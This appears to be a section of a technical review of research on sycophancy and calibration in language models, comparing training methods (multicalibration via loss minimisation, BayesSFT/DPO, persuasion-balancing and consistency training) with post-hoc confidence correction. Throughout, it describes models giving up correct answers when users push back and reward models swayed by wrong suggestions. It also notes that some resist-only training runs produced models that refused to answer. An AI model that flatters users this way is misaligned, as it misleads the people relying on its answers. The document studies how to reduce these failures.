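### When minimising loss gives multicalibration

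RLCR's reward doesn't use context groups. In *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show that a sufficiently flexible predictor can achieve multicalibration without using such groups in training. Their predictor is a neural network $f$ that takes a case $x$ and predicts the probability that an outcome $y$ is 1. Here, $x$ is a conversation and $y$ is 1 if the answer is correct.

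They measure multicalibration with auditors, which are functions $c$ that read both the case and the prediction and output a number between −1 and 1. The multicalibration error is at most $\gamma$ if every auditor satisfies

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[\,c(x,f(x))\,(y-f(x))\,]\bigr| \le \gamma.$$

For example, an auditor could output 1 when the user has objected and the model's confidence is above 0.80, and 0 otherwise. The left side is the average gap between confidence and accuracy in those conversations, multiplied by their share of all conversations.

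The theorem covers every auditor that a neural network with $k$ nodes can compute. Let $f$ be a network with $n$ nodes whose average squared error is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible for that size. Then, for any $\alpha > 0$, the multicalibration error of $f$ is at most $\sqrt{\alpha+\varepsilon}$ for all but at most $(k+2)/\alpha$ values of $n$.

The proof resembles the argument for the patching algorithm. If an auditor found a larger error, adding a multiple of that auditor to the prediction would lower the squared error by more than $\alpha+\varepsilon$. The improved predictor is a neural network with $k+2$ more nodes. Because $f$ was within $\varepsilon$ of the best for its size, the best possible squared error must fall by more than $\alpha$ when networks grow by $k+2$ nodes. The squared error lies between 0 and 1, so it can fall this much only a limited number of times.

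With $k = 100$, $\alpha = 0.002$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0005$, the multicalibration error is at most 0.05 except at up to 51,000 network sizes, which is about 0.5% of the first ten million. Błasiok and colleagues also show that adding a small penalty for each node to the loss removes these exceptions.

The theorem doesn't require the network to be large enough to learn the true probabilities, which makes it stronger than the earlier observation about a model that earns the maximum reward. But it assumes that training finds a network very close to the best of its size. It doesn't show that the usual training algorithms do so, or how much data they need, and the researchers warn against concluding that training automatically produces fairness. The predictor must also learn from whether answers are correct, whereas base models learn to predict the next word. A classifier trained on graded conversations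 fits the theorem better, as long as the language model whose answers it judges stays the same.

The theorem also does not cover pushback that is absent from training. The definition averages over the training population, so a group that never occurs there contributes zero, however wrong the network's confidence would be for that group. As with the earlier bounds, rare groups are also poorly protected. If 1% of the training conversations contain pushback, a limit of 0.05 would allow confidence to be completely wrong in all of them.

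### Training models to update consistently

Atwell and colleagues used their test of consistency with Bayes' rule to train Llama 3.2 1B. Their first method, BayesSFT, selects the 600 examples where the model's stated probability is closest to the one its other estimates imply. It then fine-tunes the model to state the same probability whether the prompt contains no opinion, a third party's opinion or the user's. Their second method, BayesDPO, trains the model to prefer whichever of two candidate probabilities is closer to the implied value.

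Both methods made the model's estimates more consistent with Bayes' rule, but their effect on sycophancy was mixed. The table gives the average shift in log-odds towards an opinion when the model stated its probability once.

| Model | Third party's opinion | Extra shift when the opinion was the user's | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| BayesSFT | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
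| BayesDPO | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.70 |

BayesSFT almost removed the special treatment of users, but it made the model much more responsive to third parties. With five samples for each estimate, BayesSFT increased the total shift from 0.51 to 0.77, while BayesDPO reduced it to 0.34. The training target also gives an opinion no weight as evidence, so it would be wrong when a user knew something useful. The researchers measured the trained models' consistency and how far opinions moved them, but not whether the models accepted correct objections or whether their confidence matched their accuracy.

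Atwell and colleagues also propose a post-hoc correction that needs labels only for the estimates a model makes before it receives any evidence or opinion. If the correction lowers the initial probability from 0.80 to 0.60, the odds fall from 4 to 1.5. Multiplying the later odds by the same factor, 1.5/4, lowers a later probability of 0.90 to 0.77. The correction made the estimates more consistent, but it can't remove sycophancy because it changes the odds by the same factor whether or not the user gives an opinion. For Llama 3.2 3B, the extra shift towards the user was 0.62 before correction and 0.61 afterwards.

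### Balancing resistance and acceptance

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, included good corrections in both training and testing. They had two small models debate trivia questions and explored several replies at each turn. A reply scored points for giving a correct answer and for leading to correct answers later. The researchers then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies, using a balanced mix of cases where the model should resist persuasion and cases where it should accept it.

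For comparison, they trained some models only to resist pushback and others only to accept it. The test had equal numbers of attempts to overturn correct answers and attempts to correct wrong ones. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 70B.

| Training | Correct after a misleading argument | Correct after a helpful argument | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
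| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training Llama 3.1 8B only to resist misleading arguments raised its resistance from 27% to 55%, but its acceptance of corrections fell from 59% to 19%. A test that used only misleading arguments could miss this drop.

When a user merely asked whether the model was sure, the original 70B model's accuracy fell from 73% to 40%, while the balanced model's stayed at 73%. The models trained only to resist were also stable, but at about 44% accuracy, because some training runs had produced models that refused to answer.

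Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict 96% of the balanced 8B model's decisions about whether to switch from the probabilities it assigned to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident either speaker sounded added little to the prediction. Comparing the two answers works when the model can recognise the correct one, but it helps less when a user knows something the model doesn't, because the user's reliability should then affect the decision.

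This is the best evidence so far that training can reduce harmful flips without suppressing useful ones. But the main results cover answers rather than calibration, the persuaders were language models, and the questions were mostly trivia.

### Training a model to ignore suggestions

Consistency training teaches a model to respond as if the user had made no suggestion. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared two versions in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. The first fine-tunes the model to give the answer it gave to the plain question when the prompt also includes a suggestion. The second trains the model's internal activations for the prompt with the suggestion to match those for the plain question. Neither requires an answer key, because the training targets come from the model itself.

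Both versions reduced sycophancy in four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash without a general loss of accuracy on plain questions. But the sycophancy test measured only how often the models followed wrong suggestions, not whether they accepted good corrections or stayed calibrated. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that models might learn to ignore too much.

*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) introduced a version of consistency training that uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose an answer equally often whether or not the prompt suggests it. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared this method with three others, including the two that Irpan and colleagues tested. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on 1,213 questions, each preceded by a suggested answer.

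All four methods made the models less likely to follow wrong suggestions, but correct suggestions lost about as much influence. On questions that the models got wrong without help, the drop for correct suggestions differed from the drop for wrong ones by only −2 to +7 percentage points. This happened because a model can fully satisfy the training objective by ignoring the suggestion. The researchers also tried fine-tuning targets that accounted for whether the suggestion was correct, but this mostly weakened the training's effect on wrong suggestions too.

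The training also transferred poorly when the suggestion appeared elsewhere in the prompt. When the suggestion came first, as in training, every method removed at least 80% of its harmful influence on the test set. When it came after the answer options, the two methods that match internal signals removed only 14% to 28%. Transfer to other kinds of misleading cue, such as a planted earlier answer, was also weaker, although the reinforcement learning version did best. An ordinary objection comes after both the question and the model's answer, so the training might help little against it. The experiment didn't test full conversations in which a user objects, and both models were small.

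Other work points to the same trade-off. When Shapira, Cheng and Orgad used system prompts or changes to activations to reduce sycophancy, larger drops in responsiveness to users tended to come with larger drops in responsiveness to reliable sources (the correlation was 0.87 in frontier models and 0.90 in open ones). Gupta, Zhang and Jin report that Africa and Mani found consistency training made already sycophantic models more sycophantic.

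Perfect consistency wouldn't produce calibrated confidence either. As in the earlier example of a model that ignores its users, a model should become less confident when an informed user disagrees, even if it should keep its answer.

### Preference training can work in the opposite direction

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia proved that training a model on human preferences can increase its agreement with false beliefs. If a developer trains a model for calibration first, later preference training might undo the gains, so the order of the stages could matter.

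*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether users' suggestions also influence reward models, which learn to predict people's preferences. On MMLU questions that the reward models judged correctly without a suggestion, a wrong suggestion made them prefer the wrong answer in 22% to 55% of cases, depending on the model. Removing an internal signal associated with agreement often helped, but for one model on a set of mathematics questions, it raised the rate from 76% to 89%.

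Yao and colleagues found that when an objection names an alternative, most assistant-trained models give up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Under RLCR's reward, a model would lose more reward on average by abandoning a firmly held answer than a loosely held one, provided that firmness reflected the chance of being correct. However, preference training doesn't necessarily make calibration worse. Sahoo detected no significant harm even with a direct reward for agreement.

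### Training compared with post-hoc correction

The choice between training and correction depends on what the developer can change and what kind of error matters most.

| | Training | Post-hoc correction |
|---|---|---|
| Answer quality | Can prevent harmful flips and encourage useful ones, but can also reduce accuracy | Leaves answers unchanged unless software uses the confidence to choose |
| Guarantee | Theorems describe the best possible policy or network, not the result of a particular training run | Theorems cover the chosen groups, given enough labels and similar new conversations |
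| Access | Needs the weights or a suitable fine-tuning service | Needs a confidence signal, which can be a number in the model's text |
| Labels | Calibration rewards need graded answers; consistency training doesn't | Needs graded answers from every protected group |
| Updating | Requires another training run and new tests for side effects | Requires refitting a small function |

Neither approach clearly requires less labeling. RLCR used 20,000 questions with known answers, while the earlier estimates for correction ranged from thousands of labels to far more, depending on the groups and the permitted error. An answer key can be reused to reward every new response the model tries, and it can also automatically supply the labels that a correction needs for the current model's answers. Questions without an answer key are expensive to grade with either approach.

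The guarantee for correction is stronger in practice because developers can run the procedure it covers. It still fails if users become less reliable or the developer leaves out an important group. Training could generalise better to unfamiliar conversations, as RLCR did to unfamiliar datasets, but developers would have to test this.

### Auditing and correcting a trained model

An audit of a trained model should cover each context separately and include kinds of pushback absent from training. Gupta, Zhang and Jin's results suggest varying where the suggestion appears in the conversation. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' results show why good corrections might make up half of an evaluation. *Room to Reconsider* also recommends letting models write full replies and reporting both how often they correct mistakes and how often they give way. A calibration audit would also report average confidence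 and accuracy in each context, at several confidence levels.

Suppose that after training, the model in the running example gets 400 of the 500 disputed answers right, up from 250, and still gets 450 of the other 500 right. If it gives every answer a confidence of 0.90, it is calibrated without pushback but 10 percentage points overconfident under pushback. A correction can remove this overconfidence by lowering the confidence in disputed answers to 0.80, but it could not have recovered the 150 answers that training did.

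The developer should fit this correction after the last round of training, using questions that the model didn't train on. A correction fitted earlier may make the model's confidence less accurate. For example, a rule that lowered confidence in disputed answers from 0.90 to 0.50 might have suited the original model, but it would leave the improved one 30 points underconfident. After each later update, the developer should audit the model again and, if its errors have changed, fit a new correction.
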